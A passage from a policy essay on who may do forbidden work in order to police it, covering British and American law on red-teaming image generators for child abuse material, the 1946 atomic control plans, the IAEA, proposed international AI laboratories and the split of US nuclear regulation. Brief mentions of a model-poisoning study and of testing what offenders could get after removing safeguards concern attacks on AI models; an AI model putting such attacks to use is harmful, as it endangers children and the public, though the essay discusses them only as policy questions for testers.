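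Critics of a powerful public body worry about how far its powers would extend, and some of their evidence comes from bills. A 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose text is on congress.wiki, would create a federal testing programme and have it consider measures including "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely. In June 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a separate bill, described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, to give the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) attacked it for combining government ownership with a new system of regulation. If Congress passed both of Sanders's bills, the government would own half of the companies that its new department could close, and would lose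 money whenever the department was strict.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban and would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. To decide when a pause can safely end, officials need evidence about what larger models can do. Marcus's position may therefore require more public testing than a permanent ban would.

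A body can also grow too close to industry without owning any of it. AISI did its poisoning study with Anthropic, whose models it tests. The University of Bristol reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior official in AISI's parent department, wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. The department would have to explain a failed test to the companies it hopes to attract, though this does not show that AISI treats any company leniently. A body with its own chips and skilled staff depends less on companies' goodwill, which is a reason to let it train models. But it would hire many of those staff from the same few companies, and some would expect to go back.

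The fear of a state monopoly applies to very little of the training that testers do now. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than a ten-millionth of the compute behind Grok 4 and far too little to dominate an industry. The fear would apply more to a government that trained its own frontier model for use in investigations, since the same model could also do commercial or military work. Limiting the size of the oversight body's training runs would address much of that worry, and AISI's published runs would fit under a fairly low limit.

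## Detecting child abuse images when possessing them is a crime

The law on child sexual abuse images can already make it a crime for an oversight body to test a model, as some of the AI bills before Congress might. Britain and the United States both forbid people to make or possess such images, including realistic ones generated by AI. Yet developers have to train software on illegal images for it to recognise new ones, and testers who check whether an image generator can produce such images may produce some themselves.

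### Known images and new ones

Much of this detection doesn't require training a model. Software can compute a hash, a short string of characters that identifies an image. A company can compare the hash of every upload with a list of hashes of known illegal images and block any match, without holding the known images itself. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material online and gets it removed, offers small businesses a tool called *Image Intercept* that works this way.

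Somebody still has to hold the original images. In Britain, the police keep them in the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which contains millions of files from their investigations. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), border officers can scan a phone for CAID material in about 15 seconds. The scan alerts the officer to a match without showing the image, but it misses anything outside the database, including newly made images.

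To find new abuse images, companies need a classifier that has to be trained partly on illegal images. Demand for these classifiers is growing. Under rules that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, finalised in November, large platforms must look for abuse images that nobody has seen before, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). AI also adds to the demand, because a newly generated image isn't on any list of hashes. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

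A body enforcing a training cap would find it easier to build classifiers than developers of child abuse image detectors do, because the sample training runs its classifiers learn from are small enough to be legal. Testing whether an image generator can produce abuse images is more like the body's most thorough fine-tuning tests, since in both cases the tester may have to produce the forbidden thing to find out whether somebody else could.

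### Who may hold the images in Britain

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to "make" an indecent photograph of a child, with a maximum sentence of ten years. In *R v Bowden* (1999) the Court of Appeal held that downloading an image counts as making one. By that reasoning, an engineer who copies police images onto a server to train a classifier is also making them.

At the time, even people fighting abuse had no specific defence to this charge. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 created a defence for anyone who can prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a separate one for the intelligence agencies. Parliament later added a defence for Ofcom.

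The 2003 defence doesn't mention the IWF, and people can disagree about what is "necessary". Prosecutors and police chiefs therefore published a memorandum in 2004 that recognises the IWF's role and explains how they would treat people who handle images to report or remove them. The IWF is one of only a few charities in the world licensed to search for this material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025).

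The memorandum protects the IWF's analysts reasonably well, but it is only guidance on prosecutors' discretion, and prosecutors can revise it. It also predates modern classifiers. The police evidently think some automated sorting is lawful, since in 2019 the Home Office announced trials of software that grades CAID images by severity. A private company that trained a classifier on such images would have to rely on the general defence and hope that a court agreed the work was necessary.

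### The authorised testers

The 2003 defence is harder to apply to testing a generator. The tester creates new images, and a company that checks its own product isn't obviously investigating a crime. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). He repeated the warning in the House of Lords later that month, telling peers that public safety organisations faced the same danger as developers (Parallel Parliament (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

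The government responded by amending the Crime and Policing Bill. An earlier clause would have let a minister authorise tests for child abuse images. The new clauses extended this to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the two sections on testing came into force two months later. The table sets out how the scheme works, based on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and the UK government's explanation in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

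| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who authorises testers? | A Secretary of State, meaning a senior minister |
| Who can be a tester? | Anyone the minister authorises, including government staff |
| What may they do? | Investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or test whether it can |
| On what conditions? | Those in the regulations or set by the minister, who may gain power to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
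| What if they break the conditions? | The regulations may create an offence punishable by a fine |
| Who pays? | Testers may have to pay fees that cover the government's costs |
| What does Parliament control? | Both Houses must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation |

The sections now in force only give ministers the power to write the regulations that would create the defence, so no tester can rely on it until those regulations exist. There was no sign of them by early December 2026, more than a year after the government announced the scheme. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government promised a group of experts to help design the safeguards, including measures to prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing, and named AI developers and the IWF as likely testers.

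Ministers could also authorise the AI Security Institute, which has already published child-safety work with Thorn, an American charity that builds detection software. A department would be licensing its own staff, a conflict of interest like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The memorandum calls authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" that needs no parliamentary vote. That is reasonable for a routine renewal, but less so when the applicant is part of the department that decides.

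The scheme does address what to do with an illegal model once somebody has found it, a problem that a training ban would share. The same Act makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI model optimised to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. Other organisations could use the testing defence to keep an offender's model and study it. The defence might also protect a tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model to see how easily an offender could adapt it, because adapting a model is among the listed offences. However, the Act refers to testing whether a technology "may be used" to create illegal material, and a court might read that as covering only the technology in its existing form.

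Building a detector is largely outside the scheme. A company that trains a classifier to scan uploads isn't testing whether another technology can create illegal images, so it would still depend on the 2003 defence. The scheme might cover a classifier built to check a generator's output during an authorised test, since the Act covers work done "in connection with" testing.

### What American law allows

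Federal law makes it a crime to possess or distribute these images. A company that knows of them on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, as the campaign group EFF explains in *STOP CSAM Only Harms Americans’ Privacy* (2025). Congress has protected the people this system depends on:

- **Companies** must preserve what they report for a year, and may keep it longer to reduce online child exploitation. They have limited immunity for reporting and preserving, which they lose if they act recklessly.
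- **NCMEC** has a similar immunity for running the reporting system. It may give companies hashes to help them block images, but not the images themselves.
- **Police and courts** must keep the images in their own custody during a prosecution, so even the defence's experts normally examine them on government premises.

A company's right to keep material longer could plausibly cover training a classifier, although Congress didn't mention training. Thorn says it trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reporting system.

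The protections are so narrow that storage has required separate legislation. A 2024 law protected vendors that store material for NCMEC. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would do the same for cloud companies hired by police forces, if they meet security requirements (BillTrack50, *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, 2025). The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House (Congress Docket, *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, 2025). An AI monitoring body's contractors would need similar protection.

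Model testers have no comparable legal protection. Federal law offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. An automated test might produce hundreds, and the defence covers only possession. The companies' immunity wouldn't help either, because it covers reporting images found on their services, not deliberately trying to generate them.

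Several proposals would change this, though not all of them cover testing. The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act would have a federal agency write a voluntary framework for removing abuse images from training data. Developers who follow it would get conditional immunity from civil lawsuits, but not from criminal prosecution. The bill has made no progress since its introduction in July 2025, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes that states adopt a "good-faith" safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet set conditions. State laws of that kind would leave the federal offence in place.

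### Why a promise not to prosecute is not enough

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to let companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current law frightens companies away from testing because it doesn't distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

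Prosecutors would probably not charge a careful tester at a well-known company. But the company's lawyers have to advise on what the law permits, and the penalty for getting it wrong is prison. Pfefferkorn compares these testers to computer security researchers, whom the Justice Department began to protect in 2022, as Newser reports. That protection also shows the limits of relying on prosecutors, because it is a policy on which cases to bring. A later administration can reverse it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

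The British scheme is sturdier because the law itself permits particular people to do particular work. A tester would need an authorisation, a purpose that fits the Act's definition, and procedures that meet the minister's conditions, such as secure storage. The new defence does not protect someone who has good intentions but no authorisation. This is stricter than a general good-faith rule, under which a court decides afterwards whether the defendant was sincere, and it lets testers know before they begin whether the defence covers them.

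An authorised tester would raise the British defence after being charged, so they could still face an investigation. The defence also applies only in Britain. A tester with British permission who ran the model on servers in Virginia could be committing a US federal crime. A monitoring body that rents chips in several countries would need each of them to recognise its exemption.

### Objections

Child protection groups mostly accept the testing defence but think it too weak, because it permits testing without requiring any. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would have required online services to assess the risk that people could use them to generate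 these images, and given regulated services two working days to report any risk to Ofcom (UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers). A supporter argued in March 2026 that voluntary commitments were "simply not enough" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

The government didn't commit to compulsory testing. When asked about it, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services by regulation, and they must publish those regulations in draft or report on their progress by 31 December 2026. The objection is sound, but a duty to test would have been unfair while testing could be a crime, so the defence had to come first.

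A more basic worry is that testing adds to the stock of illegal images. Some may resemble real children, and any of them could leak. Testers can reduce the danger by checking only whether a model refuses a request, or by having software assess and delete the output before anyone sees it. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry's Tech Coalition, stresses the legal and ethical limits on what testers may generate. But testers learn little from a refusal about what an offender could get after removing the safeguards. No one can judge whether the secure alternative is secure enough until the British rules exist.

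Some people will also object to letting AI companies test themselves. A company could use its authorisation to appear responsible, or claim that images its staff made for other reasons were made for testing. But the defence would cover only authorised testing, and wouldn't excuse a company that released a dangerous model anyway. The penalties are a weaker point, because the new offence of breaking the conditions could carry no more than a fine, while making the images carries up to ten years in prison. The regulations should state that a tester who seriously breaks the conditions also loses the defence.

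The Scottish Parliament's delegated powers committee had a different concern, that a minister in London could excuse people from parts of Scotland's separate criminal law after consulting Scottish ministers but without needing their consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reports that both the UK and Scottish governments wanted the same rules for testers everywhere. The UK government also argued that waiting for consent could slow authorisations. The committee answered that the two parliaments could have coordinated separate laws, but it accepted the power in principle. Scottish ministers were willing to give up a veto for faster authorisations, but in an AI treaty the United States and China would be much less likely to let somebody else decide who may break the ban on their territory.

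## The 1946 plan for an atomic authority that would do the forbidden work itself

Britain's testing law bans an activity but lets a few approved people do some of it. In 1946 the United States proposed going much further with the atomic bomb, by creating an international authority that would own the uranium, run the dangerous plants and do all the research on atomic explosives. Every country would give up the right to do any of this itself. The proposal failed, but its drafters argued at length that inspectors have to do the kind of work they police.

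The plan appears in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson chaired the State Department committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal chaired the five consultants who wrote it. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The consultants worked for about seven weeks. At first they expected only to list the options, but they unanimously agreed on this plan.

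### Why inspection alone would fail

A country that makes nuclear fuel for power goes through most of the steps of making a bomb. If a treaty banned only bombs, inspectors would have to visit lawful plants and work out what the owners meant to do with the product. The consultants preferred a rule that only the authority could mine uranium or build a plutonium reactor. If an inspector found a mine run by anyone else, it would be a violation, whatever the owner said it was for.

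A training cap has the same advantage over a ban on "dangerous" AI, because a run above the cap is illegal whatever its purpose. But this advantage comes from forbidding countries to do the work, whether or not the authority is allowed to do it. A cap without exceptions would be even clearer.

In their opening section, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants also argue that the authority must do its own research to catch violations. They reason that inspectors cannot search intelligently for a process they have never heard of, and that a country that discovers a new way to cheat will hide it. The inspecting agency therefore has to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it.

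Their example was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants separated uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, and consumed huge amounts of power. Inspectors who knew only Oak Ridge would look for enormous plants. Barnard and colleagues thought such plants would probably always be large, but warned that no law of nature required it. They were right to warn of this, because gas centrifuges, which later replaced the Oak Ridge methods, do the same job in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the electricity.

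The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want to be inspectors. The job would be largely auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Inspectors would also have to track where a country's scientists worked, and probably its students too. The consultants considered these human problems even more important than the technical ones.

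An agency that developed atomic energy could offer scientists more interesting work than one that only inspected, and they could do much of the inspecting as part of that work. An engineer from the authority might visit a national laboratory to advise on its reactor and notice that something was wrong. Barnard and colleagues put great weight on the "inseparability" of development and control among the authority's staff, although the United States later split those two functions at home.

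### The authority's own research on bombs

The plan divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. The authority alone would mine and refine uranium, separate uranium-235, make plutonium and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power reactors, mostly under licence.

The authority would study explosives mainly to tell where the line between dangerous and safe activities should run. If somebody discovered that another material could make a bomb, the authority had to be the first to know. The consultants thought an agency that was not qualified to re-examine the line could not "deserve confidence". They also considered banning all research on atomic weapons, but thought the ban would be hard to enforce and that it would be dangerous for everyone to remain ignorant of what such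 weapons could do.

The case for calibration runs, which would show whether a training cap is set at the right level, is very similar. The line the consultants drew between safe and dangerous work soon began to look doubtful. They had classed some power reactors as safe because the fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with material that made it unsuitable for bombs, though they admitted that new discoveries might change this. Three months later the American negotiator told the United Nations that the public had overestimated denaturing. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which many people had thought unsuitable for a bomb. Only a government that still worked on weapons could have done that test.

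The authority would hold so much dangerous material that a country might be tempted to seize it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They expected a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, to supervise the authority roughly as congressional committees supervise American agencies.

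Spreading the work across countries would protect an AI body less well than an atomic authority. A country that seized a plutonium plant would still need time to build a bomb, up to a year by the American estimate of 1946, and other countries would notice the seizure. But a model's weights could be copied secretly and used almost at once, and each extra site that held them would add another chance to copy them.

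### What Baruch kept and changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, presented the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the consultants' main idea. The authority would manage or own every atomic activity that could threaten world security and would lead the world in atomic knowledge. It would also have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives, for the reason the consultants had given.

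Baruch's main additions were fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto them. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could otherwise block enforcement. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the time, writes that the Soviet Union especially disliked the ban on vetoes, because the veto had been a major condition of its joining the UN.

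The United States would stop making bombs only once an adequate system of control was working. Countries would hand over their atomic activities in stages, and the authority would take on explosives research last. Acheson's committee pointed out that the authority would not need to know how to build a bomb until then. So for its first years, the authority would have inspected other people's work without the knowledge that the consultants said made inspection reliable.

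### The Soviet objections and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months of ratification. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, with no international inspectors. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to disarm and trust other governments to comply.

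On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), based on the American principles, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report repeats the proposal that only the international agency may carry out atomic research "for destructive purposes" and rules out any veto over the agency's work.

A cable the Australian delegates sent home that evening, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946), lists Gromyko's main objections, which did not include the agency's research on explosives. He argued that the plan did not place the agency within the Security Council's system, that the veto clause amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

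The Soviet government made a more detailed proposal in June 1947, which Goldschmidt reprints. Countries would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them periodically and investigate suspected violations. The proposal also gave the commission its own research laboratories and experimental installations, so that it could keep up with the latest achievements and have skilled staff for inspections.

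The Soviet Union had therefore accepted much of the American argument about competence. Both sides wanted inspectors who also did research, but the Soviet plan restricted that research to peaceful uses. Gromyko's strongest objection was to foreigners running Soviet industry, rather than to their doing research. He called ownership and management by the agency "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

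The delegates might still have quarrelled seriously over explosives research even if they had settled everything else. Western positions usually won with nine or ten votes, against two at most. If the authority had a similar majority, the Soviet Union would have had to accept that only an organisation led by its rivals could legally study bombs. The talks broke down long before anyone had to decide this.

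The majority rejected the Soviet plan by nine votes to two in April 1948, partly because it offered no effective way to find secret plants. The commission announced in May that it had reached an impasse. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which hid the locations of its factories as protection against an American atomic attack, wanted the bombs gone before it let inspectors in.

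Perhaps neither government expected success. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the 1946 vote. Goldschmidt later wondered whether the majority had missed a unique chance by dismissing the Soviet plan, but he doubted that any negotiation could have finished before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would accept an inspectorate that does forbidden research.

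### An inspectorate that builds no weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is closer to the Soviet plan than to the American one. Countries own their reactors and fuel, which the agency inspects. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. The treaty allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which would include the IAEA.

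The IAEA does handle bomb materials. Its inspectors bring small samples of uranium and plutonium back from the plants they visit. Laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, measure the samples to check what the operators declared, and keep reference materials of known composition to test their instruments. Most samples weigh a few grams or less, whereas the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Small amounts can still contaminate a room, as happened in August 2008 when a sealed bottle of plutonium burst in a storeroom safe at Seibersdorf. The IAEA reported no injuries and no release outside.

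The IAEA needs no exemption from the NPT to keep these samples, because the treaty bans weapons and lets countries hold nuclear material for peaceful purposes. But the agency's founding statute requires it to protect the material it holds from theft, sabotage and seizure, and to avoid storing large amounts of fissile material in any one country or region. The statute also requires the agency to apply its safety standards to its own operations. A similar clause in an AI treaty could require the monitoring body to declare its own training runs and secure its own weights, even where it was exempt from the cap.

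The IAEA also owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it stores in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. This reserve is the closest the agency has come to holding the stockpiles that the 1946 plan would have given to an atomic authority.

### AI proposals that repeat the choice

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a laboratory for artificial general intelligence much like the authority proposed in 1946. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. MAGIC would have the exemption from the start, whereas Miotti's draft treaty of the same year left it out.

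*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, also gives the sole right to train above the highest limit to one international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). A separate international commission would oversee the limits, so the people who wanted a larger run would not set the rules.

Haydn Belfield separated the two jobs further in a 2025 paper on institutions for governing AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor how countries regulate their AI developers. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. A separate joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the largest training runs.

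| Arrangement | Who may do the most dangerous work | Who checks the others |
|---|---|---|
| American plan, 1946 | The international authority | The same authority |
| Soviet plan, 1947 | Nobody may make weapons; countries run their own plants | A commission that also does peaceful research |
| NPT and IAEA | Five countries may keep nuclear weapons | The IAEA, which builds no weapons |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Member states enforce the moratorium |
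| *A Narrow Path* | GUARD | A separate commission |
| Belfield | A joint project of the United States and its allies | An International AI Agency |

MAGIC goes well beyond what the argument about competence can justify. The consultants of 1946 wanted the authority to do explosives research so that it could recognise danger. An AI body could serve the same purpose with an occasional calibration run, whereas MAGIC would keep building the world's most capable systems. Supporters of MAGIC must also believe that somebody should build those systems and that one international laboratory would be safer than several national ones.

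Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside the question of whether governments would agree to a moratorium. The disputes of 1946 would probably recur. Washington might want the consortium running before American companies stopped training, while Beijing might want the companies to stop first. Each would also want a veto over what the consortium trained.

Under Belfield's scheme, the inspectors could do their job without owning a frontier model. But China would have to accept inspections while its rivals trained the most powerful systems in a project it was not invited to join. The NPT has a similar weakness, and Goldschmidt calls its discrimination between countries fundamental. Most countries joined anyway, but most had no realistic prospect of building a bomb soon. China already trains advanced models, so it would be giving up much more.

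### Does an inspector have to practise?

The IAEA's record suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about staff. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant, and the IAEA now has roughly that many for more than 1,300 sites. It does much of its monitoring with cameras, seals and automatic instruments, and it has found capable people for a job the consultants thought would be too dreary to attract them. It also accepts less certainty than the consultants wanted. In 1948 Goldschmidt and three fellow experts called it "completely unrealistic" to expect countries to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, as he points out, 127 countries had renounced them without that assurance.

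The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and that some of the work had been done in other buildings on the same site. One method used calutrons, electromagnetic machines like those at wartime Oak Ridge.

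Inspectors missed Iraq's calutrons mainly because they looked only at what Iraq declared and had little practical power to search elsewhere. The calutron was old and well documented, so the ignorance the consultants had warned about was not the main problem, and doing weapons research would not have got inspectors into the undeclared buildings. Governments responded by setting out wider rights of access and more sampling in a 1997 model agreement. An AI monitoring body could fail in the same way if it became very good at checking declared data centres but missed a secret one.

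North Korea is a better example of technical skill making a difference. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of samples showed that it had probably done so several times and might have more plutonium than it admitted. The analysts could tell because they knew how the composition of plutonium changes with age. They needed good instruments and practice with the material, but didn't need to build a bomb.

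When the IAEA needs weapons expertise, it borrows specialists from countries with nuclear weapons. Such specialists helped it investigate Iraq's programme and check that South Africa had dismantled the six bombs it admitted in 1993 to having built. The agency also sends samples to a network of national laboratories. The American test of 1962 provided evidence about reactor-grade plutonium that the IAEA could use without repeating the explosion.

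So an inspectorate needs hands-on practice, but much of it can stop short of the forbidden activity. An AI body's equivalent of measuring plutonium samples would be work below the cap, such as training classifiers and repeating segments of declared runs. The IAEA's experience gives the body little reason to train above the cap routinely.

Borrowing experts may be harder under an AI treaty, however. The IAEA can rely on people who know how to build bombs because some countries never stopped building them. If a training cap applied to every country, only violators would have recent experience of larger runs. The body could hire engineers who had done such runs before the ban, and developers would keep practising many of the same methods below the cap. But AI methods change much faster than bomb design, so after a few years those engineers might have to guess what a violator could do.

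## How the United States split nuclear regulation from nuclear development

The consultants of 1946 wanted the same people to develop atomic energy and police it, and the United States ran its civilian nuclear programme in much that way for twenty years. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed the companies that built reactors. In 1974 Congress gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which owned no reactors but still had to learn how they fail. Because nuclear power was licensed rather than banned, the case is better evidence about who should do an inspectorate's dangerous experiments than about exemptions from a ban.

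### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the spread of peaceful nuclear power a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to persuade hesitant companies to invest, but it also had to refuse them a licence if their plans were unsafe.

The two duties conflicted within two years, as the NRC recounts in its short history of nuclear regulation. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside safety advisers found too little information to be sure that it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, reasoning that the applicants could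 answer the safety questions during construction and that waiting might delay an important programme. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The permit angered members of Congress, who had their staff study whether to create separate agencies. The staff advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would not take purely regulatory jobs. The consultants had feared the same thing in 1946. Congress settled for publishing the advisers' reports and requiring a public hearing on every reactor.

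The AEC's regulators soon had far more work than they could handle. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that later split the agency, shows that regulation's share of the AEC's budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors rose from 4% in 1969 ($9 million of $239 million) to 14% in 1974.

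### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, because its waste products are radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. Engineers had long counted on the thick building around the reactor to contain any radioactive material that leaked out. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that molten fuel from the new, larger reactors might break through the building. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling. According to INL, the Idaho laboratory that did much of the AEC's reactor testing, nobody had tried emergency cooling in a large reactor accident.

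The AEC had been planning such a trial since the early 1960s. It wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), and drain it on purpose. But the project suffered from weak management and design changes, and the AEC moved some of the project's money to the fast breeder despite complaints from its own regulators. Suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps because they found the technical standards too demanding, and construction stopped completely in May 1968, according to INL.

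In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the tests did not prove real emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC had not expected the result, which cast doubt on the calculations it used to judge whether reactors were safe.

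The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It wanted to avoid licensing delays, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it hurriedly issued interim rules for emergency cooling. News of the tests got out anyway, and critics called for a halt to licensing.

The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings between January 1972 and July 1973, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were good enough. The AEC made small but important changes in the final rules, including lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal cladding during an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

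The NRC blames the AEC for acting hastily to protect public confidence when it should have admitted the uncertainty. It defends the AEC's regulatory staff, who often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. The NRC inherited that staff, so it has some reason to judge them favourably. But even careful regulators could do little about the test programme, because the people developing the breeder reactor controlled its budget.

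### What Congress divided

By 1973 critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse and wanted a separate agency to regulate nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power backed the same reform for nearly opposite reasons. Licensing had become slow, and the Arab oil embargo had made energy scarce. Nixon asked for a separate agency partly to speed up licensing.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It abolished the AEC and divided its work between the NRC and an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Both opened on 19 January 1975, and ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The table uses the Senate committee's plans for the regulator and the Department of Energy's figures for ERDA.

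| | NRC | ERDA |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Licensing and inspecting commercial reactors; protecting nuclear material in industry | Research on all kinds of energy, including reactors; making nuclear weapons |
| Staff | About 1,900 | 7,222 |
| Budget for 1975 | $125 million | $3.6 billion |
| National laboratories | None | All of the AEC's |

The original bill would have left the regulator to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected that this was much like the existing practice. If the regulator could only evaluate other people's research, ERDA would still decide which questions to research. The committee therefore gave the regulator a research office with its own staff and full access to ERDA's laboratories. About $53 million of the planned $125 million was for research.

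The office did not need its own laboratories. The committee expected most of the AEC's 54 reactor safety research staff to move to the regulator. These staff were managers who decided what to study and paid contractors to do the experiments, mostly in government laboratories. The final Act kept this arrangement, and the U.S. Code still requires other federal agencies to provide the NRC with research services for payment.

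The NRC did not license ERDA's non-commercial research reactors, which had to satisfy ERDA's own safety officials. LOFT was one of these reactors, so the NRC could commission a deliberate accident there without an exemption from its own rules. A cap on AI training could work similarly if one government laboratory were allowed to exceed it and the monitoring body could order runs there. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust the laboratory.

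### The reactor in Idaho

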